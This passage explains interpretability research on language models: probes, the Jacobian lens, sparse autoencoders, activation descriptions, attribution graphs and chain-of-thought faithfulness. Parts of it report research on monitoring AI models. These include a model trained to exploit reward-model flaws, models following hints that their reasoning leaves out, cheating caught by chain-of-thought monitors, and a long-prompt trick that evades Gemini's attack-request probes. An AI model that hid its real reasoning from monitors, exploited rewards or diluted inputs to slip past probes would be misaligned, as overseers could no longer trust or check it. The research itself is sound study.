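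Smolensky used coffee as an example. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee, but it includes details such as a hot brown liquid touching porcelain. Doing the same with a can of coffee leaves a pattern that has more to do with dry granules. The two patterns are similar but not identical, so the word "coffee" refers to a family of patterns rather than one exact item in the network.

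Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that distributed representations don't account for the structure of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, from parts that can change places. A pattern that only contains features for John, Mary and loving has no such parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network either fails to explain this ability or explains it by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the explanation lies in the symbols.

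If a vision network adds up the directions for "lorry", "cyclist", "left" and "right", it gets the same total whether the cyclist is on the left and the lorry on the right or the other way round. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. They suggest using a separate group of units for each role, or including units for combinations such as "cyclist on the left". They also describe distributed representations as one way of implementing symbolic schemes, rather than an alternative to them, but add that the symbolic description might capture only the coarse features of what the network does.

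If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right about a particular network, someone could in principle write out its reasoning in symbols without losing anything important. If Smolensky is right, such an account would be correct in ordinary cases but would sometimes fail, and readers couldn't tell from its wording when it had. Researchers can't determine who is right from the network's correct answers alone, because both kinds of network could produce them, so they have to examine its internal workings.

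### Concepts as directions

Many researchers now look for directions in the space of activations instead of symbols or single units. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks represent features as such directions, like the three for the horse, tram and snowplough. If "coffee" had nearly the same direction in a cup and in a can, a program could measure how strongly that direction was present and print the word. Smolensky's objection would then matter much less.

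The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs use to represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen", which suggests that a direction in the embeddings represents gender. But results like this depend on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

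Researchers studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. They tried to read the colour of the stone on each square with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations. It was right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested that the network didn't store the board in a linear way. When they instead probed for whether each stone belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did store the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A representation can therefore seem impossible to put into words because researchers have tested the wrong concepts.

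Reading a property from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. A better test is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into directions, to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased this feature, the model started writing about the bridge.

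Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. They think the weak version is hard to test. Finding a linear direction for gender in one model doesn't show that other features have one, or that gender has one in other models, and researchers can always blame a failure on a poor choice of feature. Researchers did this with Othello, although their new choice of feature led to a clear prediction that could have failed. Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature definition and dataset each time.

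There is also evidence that some relations have no such direction. In one study the survey covers, researchers found linear representations for pairs that often appear together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rare pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. This suggests that a program could name some of the facts a network relies on but not others from the same layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strongest form of the hypothesis "almost certainly false" for today's language models, but accepts that directions are good approximations for some features that people understand.

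### Days of the week

The clearest exceptions are features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. The circle also makes it easy to add days. Each day is a seventh of a turn, so "two days after Saturday" is two-sevenths of a turn past Saturday, which ends at Monday.

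Engels and colleagues changed these circles in two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded from the effects that the models use them to work out such sums. They point out that the circle still lies in a flat, two-dimensional part of the space, so it is linear in a looser sense. The circle isn't especially hard to describe, because a person only needs two readings instead of one and the knowledge that the shape is a circle.

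It is harder to know what the points between the days mean. Engels and colleagues found that phrases about earlier times moved the pattern towards the previous day and phrases about later times moved it towards the next, so a point between Tuesday and Wednesday might stand for Tuesday night. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activations round the circle in equal steps and measured how the model's output changed. The output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states.

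Clock times shifted the pattern by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Words unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. Gupta and colleagues then pushed the activations halfway to the next day in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and the predicted hour barely changed. "Tuesday night" would therefore have been a plausible but wrong name for the point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The model represented the time of day along a direction almost at right angles to the circle, and pushing the activations that way changed the prediction by one to two hours.

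## Reading a network's internal state while it runs

Researchers needed many runs on specially written sentences to find out how a model represents the days of the week. Once they know which direction stands for a property, however, a program can measure it on every new input while the network is running. A linear probe, like the ones that read the Othello board, does this with one weighted sum:

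w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights the probe learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. A high score means the property is probably present.

Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, has 8,192 activations per layer for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A probe therefore needs about 8,192 multiplications per token. The model does roughly 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so the probe adds about a ten-millionth to the work.

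### Catching invented names

Language models sometimes produce names, dates and citations that don't exist, which researchers call hallucination. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect such items while a model is still writing:

1. A model wrote long answers to thousands of factual questions.
2. A second language model, with access to web search, marked each name, date or citation as supported or not.
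3. The probe learned to predict those marks from the activations for each token, at a layer close to the output.
4. For each item, the program took the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the probe gave a randomly chosen invented item a higher score than a genuine one 87% of the time. Methods that measure the model's uncertainty did so at most 71% of the time. When the threshold was set so that the probe flagged 10% of the genuine items, it caught 65% of the invented ones.

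Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them invented. At that threshold, the probe would flag 13 of the invented items, miss the other 7, and wrongly flag 8 genuine ones. Obeso and colleagues raised the share of invented items caught to 72% by also training small additions to the model's weights, but unlike using the probe alone, this can change what the model writes.

The marks contain mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the marking procedure found 81% of them and wrongly rejected 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the marks.

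Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model mid-answer and make it output "I don't know". Reducing hallucinations by a useful amount meant losing about half of the correct answers, and they concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough for production.

A high score means that a name is probably invented, but it doesn't show why the model produced it. Probes trained on one model worked almost as well on text that a different model had written. In that test, the first model only read the finished text, so its probe can't have detected how the other model came up with the name.

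*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar gap between detecting errors and explaining them. Pushing activations along the direction a probe had found did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

The same paper found that, in models with more than 410 million weights, the model's confidence in its output detected errors at least as well as a probe did. The results of Obeso and colleagues partly agree. On short trivia questions, one measure of uncertainty beat the plain probe on the smaller of their two main models, but the probe was clearly better on long answers. Still, a probe can give a warning before the model has written anything.

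Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network improves detection, according to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025). But a more flexible probe makes it harder to tell whether the model had already computed the property or the probe derived it from other information.

### Probes in a public product

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes use the activations that Gemini computes while it processes a user's prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them.

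Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a probe gives each token a score of 5 if it belongs to a request for attack code and −1 otherwise, and the program averages the scores. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens averages 2. If the user hides the same ten tokens in a 10,000-token document, the average is −0.99 and the request gets through. Taking the highest single score gives 5 in both cases, but then one odd token could set off an alarm. Kramár and colleagues chose to take a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and use the highest.

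Their best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. The comparison uses a combined error rate that gives most weight to false alarms. The new designs didn't significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the probes.

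If the program blocks a prompt because the probe's score passed the threshold, that is the true reason for the block, and it is available immediately. The program could also show the ten tokens with the highest average score, which would accurately show where the alarm came from but not why those tokens scored highly.

### A direction for every word

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary without labelled examples. It works as follows:

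1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts of ordinary text.
2. At a given layer, calculate how a small change in the activations for one token would change the final layer's activations for that token and all later ones. The result is a table of gradients, called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over all the tokens and prompts to get a single matrix J for the layer.
4. To interpret new activations h, multiply them by J, rescale the result, and multiply it by W, the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token.

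In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W × norm(J × h)

The highest-scoring words form a short list of those that these activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

For a model with 8,192 activations per layer and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one readout takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, which adds less than 2% to the computation in the forward pass. Checking for one chosen word takes as little computation as running a probe.

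Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the word "spider" appeared in the readout from its middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, a swap produced the answer that fitted the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

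The researchers also swapped the answers directly to check whether the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the animals had its effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used "spider" as a step towards the number.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the activations for each concept into a part that a few of the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore seems to find the small part of a model's internal state that the model can put into words.

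A readout can still mislead someone who wants to know why the model did something, because it doesn't always show whether the model is using a word for its current task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked for the passage's language or a famous author in that language. But when they asked for a continuation, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

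The opposite also happened, when the model used a character count that the lens did not show. The model could continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which depends on that count, but no number appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

Around 25 of these directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Suppressing the strongest ones severely damaged the model's ability to answer questions with an unstated intermediate step, but hardly affected simple tasks such as classifying a text as positive or negative. Many automated decisions are also classifications, so a list of these words might explain little about them.

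The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Anthropic's researchers ran the tests on the company's own models, but *J-Space*, an outside write-up, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, doesn't depend on a vocabulary. It learns to reproduce its own input with only a few active features at a time, in two steps:

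f = max(0, E × h + b)

ĥ = D × f + c

The first step turns the activations h into a list f of feature strengths, usually much longer than h. The second step adds up one direction per feature, each multiplied by its strength, to get an approximation ĥ of the original activations. E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

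The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features.

An autoencoder might learn exactly the three directions that the network used to store a horse, a tram and a snowplough in two units, and use them to both encode and decode. It would then reconstruct a horse alone perfectly, but a horse and a tram together at half strength, giving (0.25, 0.435) when the true activations are (0.5, 0.87). The autoencoder would identify the right features but lose half of the signal. A person who reads only the features can't know what the missing half would have contributed to the decision.

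The features come without names, so a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for what they have in common. This happens before the system goes into use, so a program can display the labels immediately. But a label that fits the strongest activations may be wrong for weaker ones, which also affect the output.

Researchers also choose the number of features. An autoencoder with only two couldn't have a separate feature for each of the horse, the tram and the snowplough. One with a hundred might split "tram" into trams in rain and trams in sunshine. The resulting list is therefore one possible way to divide up the activations, not a unique inventory of the network's concepts.

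An autoencoder can also miss a concept that was rare in its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found this when auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Other researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The sparse autoencoder, trained on general data, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reward-model flaws that explained the odd behaviour. It didn't reliably help automated auditors find the cause.

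Computing a million feature strengths from 8,192 activations takes about 8 billion multiplications. Each layer analyzed this way adds about 12% to the total computation of a 70-billion-weight model. This is practical during a forward pass, but a person would still have to read the active features.

### Describing activations in sentences

Some researchers train a language model to describe activations in ordinary text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, then tested them on tasks very different from those used in training. The oracle is a copy of the original model with small trained additions. A program inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of ordinary tokens, and the user adds a question, such as what language the text is in.

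Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits the training data. The question can also influence the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as ten percentage points. One oracle confidently gave a reason about memorable brand names, although the activations came from a request about bypassing electronic locks.

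Oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) take several answers to the same question and use the agreement between them as a measure of certainty. This multiplies the compute needed, and an oracle could give the same wrong answer every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts even when they are present, so a concept may be there even if an oracle doesn't mention it.

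Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two copies of the language model. The first turns an activation vector h into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training reduces the average of

|h − rebuilt h|²

so the first copy learns to write descriptions that contain the information the second copy needs. Before this, both copies trained on summaries of text by another model, because otherwise the descriptions were nonsense. The summaries alone let the second copy account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. After the full training, it accounted for 60–80%.

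A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is true, because the two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also changed descriptions and observed the effect on the original model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot. The description at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word. They replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

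The descriptions nevertheless contained many false claims about the text, and training didn't reduce their number. One description of a passage about Korean history named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Deleting a false but related claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one, so training can reward claims that are nearly right. Claims about the general topic were more reliable than specific details, and so were claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

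Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The researchers managed to check one when an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the answer began, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian. So the researchers looked for training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found them.

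Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the auditing exercise with the altered Haiku model, auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The method is an improvement at generating leads, but an auditor who used it would still usually fail.

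The method is also slow, because the first copy writes about 500 tokens for each activation vector. Describing one token therefore takes about 500 times as much work as processing it. At 50 tokens a second, each description takes ten seconds, so describing every token of a 200-token answer would take about half an hour on one machine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for texts of more than about 10,000 tokens.

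### Tracing the steps between features

All of these tools describe an internal state at one point. An attribution graph instead maps how features affect one another on the way from the prompt to the output, so it comes closer to explaining why the model gave an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) introduced the method.

A current language model alternates between two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens, and blocks of units like A and B in the braking network process the information for each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates their outputs using sparse features like those of an autoencoder. They kept the attention weights at the values that the original model had computed for the prompt. One feature's direct effect on a later one is then a simple product:

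effect = activation of the first feature × fixed weight between the two

For example, if a feature for webs has an activation of 2 and the weight from it to a feature for spiders is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to the spider feature. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program, calculates these effects for all the active features, the tokens in the prompt and the possible outputs. The graph also has error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers usually prune the weakest connections and label what remains. They can test the result by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

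Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, as Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. A separate probe for each language couldn't have shown that the circuits were similar.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to check one of their text descriptions. They had given Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was processing the question, and it influenced the output more than the feature for the tool's 92 did. This finding explains the answer much better than a probe that detected "wrong tool result" would.

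However, the graph traces a replacement for the model. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an online summary of the paper, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. Error nodes can make up the difference for a particular prompt, but they have no labels, so a graph that depends on them heavily leaves part of the computation unexplained. And because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't explain why the model drew more on its own answer than on the tool's. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

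### Run-time costs

The table compares the tools on a model with 70 billion weights and 8,192 activations per layer. The first three rows are for reading one layer.

| Tool | Extra work per token | When the result is available | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 8,192 multiplications | During the forward pass | Set the threshold beforehand |
| Jacobian lens | About 1.1 billion multiplications | During the forward pass | Interpret a list of words |
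| Sparse autoencoder with a million features | About 8 billion multiplications | During the forward pass | Check the labels beforehand and read the active features |
| Text description | About 500 forward passes | Seconds for one token, minutes for a whole answer | Check the claims against other evidence |
| Attribution graph | A separate analysis of the whole prompt | After the forward pass | Prune, label and test the graph |

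The tools that come closest to explaining why a model gave an answer also take the longest. Anthropic writes that trained researchers have to interpret the output of both sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, so neither can be used to explain a decision to a driver or a patient while it is being made.

A system could still use a probe to select decisions for slower analysis, much as Gemini's probes pass uncertain prompts to a larger model. It could also save its activations as it runs, so that an investigator could apply the slower tools months later. A layer with 8,192 activations per token, stored at 16 bits each, would need 16 kilobytes per token, or about 16 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer. The saved activations would be the actual ones from the decision, but any description of them would still come from a second model that can make mistakes.

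## Written reasoning in language models as a running explanation

Activations aren't in words, so interpreting them requires probes and autoencoders. But many language models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, in text researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like an ad-hoc explanation that anyone can read without special tools.

A language model writes its reasoning one token at a time. In each forward pass, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an imaginary people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four, and the model is asked what share of the whole population that is.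 The model writes that the answer is 24% of 30%, works out 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072, and picks the option "7.2%". When it picks the option, its input includes both the question and the "0.072" it has already written.

Writing also makes longer calculations possible. Within one pass, information moves through the layers in one direction, so a model with 80 layers can do at most 80 layers' worth of work in sequence. A written token goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. In an ordinary language model, a calculation with several hundred dependent steps therefore has to go through the text at some point. But attention lets each pass use the activations from earlier tokens, so some information can reach the answer without appearing in words.

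### Text the model needs and text it doesn't

A model asked for the capital of France can write three sentences about French history before answering "Paris". If it would have given the same answer without them, those sentences contributed no more to the answer than an explanation written afterwards would have.

To find out whether a model needs its text, researchers change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways, using a model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests:

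1. They cut the text off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
2. They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In the television example, 24% became 20%, and the model went on to calculate 6% and choose a different option.
3. They replaced the text with rows of dots, in case the extra forward passes were enough to improve the answers.
4. They had another model reword the text, in case the exact wording carried hidden information.

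The dots didn't improve accuracy, and rewording made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the meaning of the text. The model relied on that meaning more in some tasks than in others. The last column gives the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the text short, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Task | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Answers changed by cutting |
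|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| Logic questions | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 2% |

On the logic questions, the written reasoning often changed the model's answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can rely on reasoning that doesn't help it. Larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could solve more of the problem without writing.

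An answer might also change because the damaged text disrupted the model's processing. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which each edit should lead to a known new answer and only a switch to that answer counts. For example, changing 24% to 20% should change the answer from 7.2% to 6%.

Other researchers look for the moment when the answer becomes fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models that write long chains of thought. At many points in the text, the researchers tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe that combines activations from many tokens, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read the text so far and report any answer it indicated.

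On general knowledge questions, the first two methods were accurate from the start, while the reader couldn't identify the answer until later. The models kept writing as if they were still working it out. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate, so the text tracked the model's internal state. For GPT-OSS, the gap between them narrowed on the harder questions but didn't close.

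In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that several families of models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before the text ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Some of these later steps could still be useful as checks, since an error found there might have changed the answer, but they don't explain how the model arrived at it.

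Decisions about what to do can be fixed even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasons for the new decision.

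### Describing a method the model didn't use

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. They traced the calculation with an attribution graph, which showed two routes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and together the two routes gave 95.

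When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method is correct and the description is convincing, but the graph showed nothing like it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add. People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasoning.

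The model gave this explanation after the answer, so the example doesn't show that a chain of thought would have been unfaithful. If the model had written the carrying steps first, it might have used them. In another experiment, the misleading text came before the answer. The user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't calculate that cosine directly. According to the graph, it divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written calculation always ended with the suggested answer. With a square root that the model could calculate, the suggestion didn't change the result.

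The written 0.8 was a false account of where the number came from, but the model may well have used it to reach the final answer. If someone had changed it to 0.6, the model might have answered 3. An editing test can therefore show that a model used a sentence without showing that the sentence is true.

Lindsey and colleagues found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they suspected what they would find in these cases. Their graphs also couldn't show why the model relied on the user's suggestion.

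### Hints that go unmentioned

A more common test adds a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model follows the hint, a faithful account should mention it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that the models Chen and colleagues tested acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time.

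These rates depend heavily on how the test is run. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues' rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 but reports 74.8% for the same model in its own experiment. It suggests that the gap may be due to its more explicit hints, a judge that accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and changes to the model. Even at the higher rate, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about a quarter of the answers that followed one.

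Young looked separately at the chain of thought and the answer that follows it, using 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open models chose the wrong option that a hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions the hint** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Reasoning doesn't mention it** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Young counted a mention of the hint whenever certain keywords appeared, which would miss paraphrases and count unrelated uses of words like "source" or "pattern". A model might also have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, in which case it left nothing out. The difference between the chains of thought and the answers is still large. GPT-OSS 120B included keywords in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers.

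*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In cases that fail the hint test, the paper replaces the whole text with three dots. If the answer changes, the model was using the text. Leaving something out is indeed different from making something up, but the omission can matter more than everything the text includes. Suppose a model reads a leaked answer key, then writes a sound derivation and uses it to reach its answer. An examiner who sees only the derivation would trust the model on the next exam, where there is no key.

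### When the task is too hard to do without writing

As Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Scott Emmons and others argued in 2025 that models might leave things out of their written reasoning only when they don't need the text. They reasoned that if a task is too hard to do without writing, the important reasoning has to appear in the text. A monitor can then find it by reading the text to detect some behaviour, whether the monitor is a person or a program. In their experiments on such tasks, monitors did this perfectly or almost perfectly.

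Bürger and colleagues tested whether this holds more generally. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, thyroid patients' records, each containing 22 facts, and asked it to choose among ten diagnoses. To find cases where the model needed written reasoning, they selected those where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and compared the results over about a thousand attempts at each version.

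Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when the record includes the patient's sex and 40.5% of the time when it doesn't. Then the patient's sex must have influenced at least

(0.50 − 0.405) / 0.50 = 19%

of the correct answers. In the experiment, the average was also 19%, among cases where removing the fact made a clear difference. It was 24% for an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. A second language model checked whether each chain of thought used the fact in its reasoning, and it almost never did.

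The model may have needed the text for something else, such as converting laboratory values, and considered the patient's sex only at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, stopped it where the model settled on an answer, and then added the patient's sex to the record. Adding it at that point had only about 7% of the full effect, or 14% for the thyroxine entry. The patient's sex must therefore have influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote, even though the text didn't present it as a reason. Even if the model needed its chain of thought about hormone levels, a doctor could read it and not learn that the diagnosis depended partly on the patient being a woman.

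Bürger and colleagues suspect that a factor reliably appears in the text only if the model has to spend many forward passes in a row on it. That would fit both sets of results, but they haven't tested it. They studied only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights. Their score doesn't fall when a model lists factors that had no influence, so a model that named every fact in the record would get a perfect score.

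Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure two other properties: whether a person can follow the text, and whether it contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Several leading models scored highly on both. These properties are useful, especially for someone checking an answer, but a text can score well on both without describing what the model did, as the schoolbook account of 36 + 59 would.

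A monitor often doesn't need a full explanation. To catch cheating, for example, it needs only text that reveals the cheating. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which monitors reliably caught leading models cheating on programming tasks. Developers can't assume this will continue, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than the model before it.

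### Summaries in place of the raw text

Some commercial products show users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. A summary is easier to read, but summarizing adds a step that can introduce errors, because it requires choosing what to leave out. The summary is a post-hoc explanation of the text, even if it appears while the model is still working.

Young's results give some idea of what a reader could lose. The answers left out the hint in 67% of the cases, and the chains of thought left it out in 12%. The answers weren't summaries, and a program designed to summarise reasoning might keep more. But if a summary seemed complete, the reader couldn't tell that the hint was missing.

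Asking the model afterwards what influenced its answer may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a sentence into a model's chain of thought, such as one telling it to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The inserted sentences affected the output, but the models didn't disclose this influence.

### The time it takes to write

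A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes 5 seconds to write 500 tokens of reasoning and 50 seconds to write 5,000. Unlike Kernel SHAP's runs, the passes that write a chain of thought mostly must run one after another, because each needs the token before it.

A chain of thought that takes 5 seconds to write also delays the decision by 5 seconds, whereas a heat map is computed after the decision and delays only the explanation. A person can start reading before the model has finished, but a 500-token chain of thought is around 375 words, which takes about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary pace.

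Developers can save some of this time by stopping a model once its answer is fixed. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to do this, and cut the number of tokens by up to 80% on the general knowledge questions and 30% on the harder science questions, with similar accuracy. With the largest savings, a 500-token text would take 1 second for the general knowledge questions and 3.5 seconds for the science questions, instead of 5 seconds. Scalena and colleagues cut the text by up to 55% in a similar way.

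Shortening written reasoning can save the most time when the model didn't need most of the text. On harder questions, much of the writing is part of the calculation, so removing it would risk a wrong answer. Written reasoning therefore takes longest to produce in the cases where it best qualifies as an ad-hoc explanation.

### Reasoning without text

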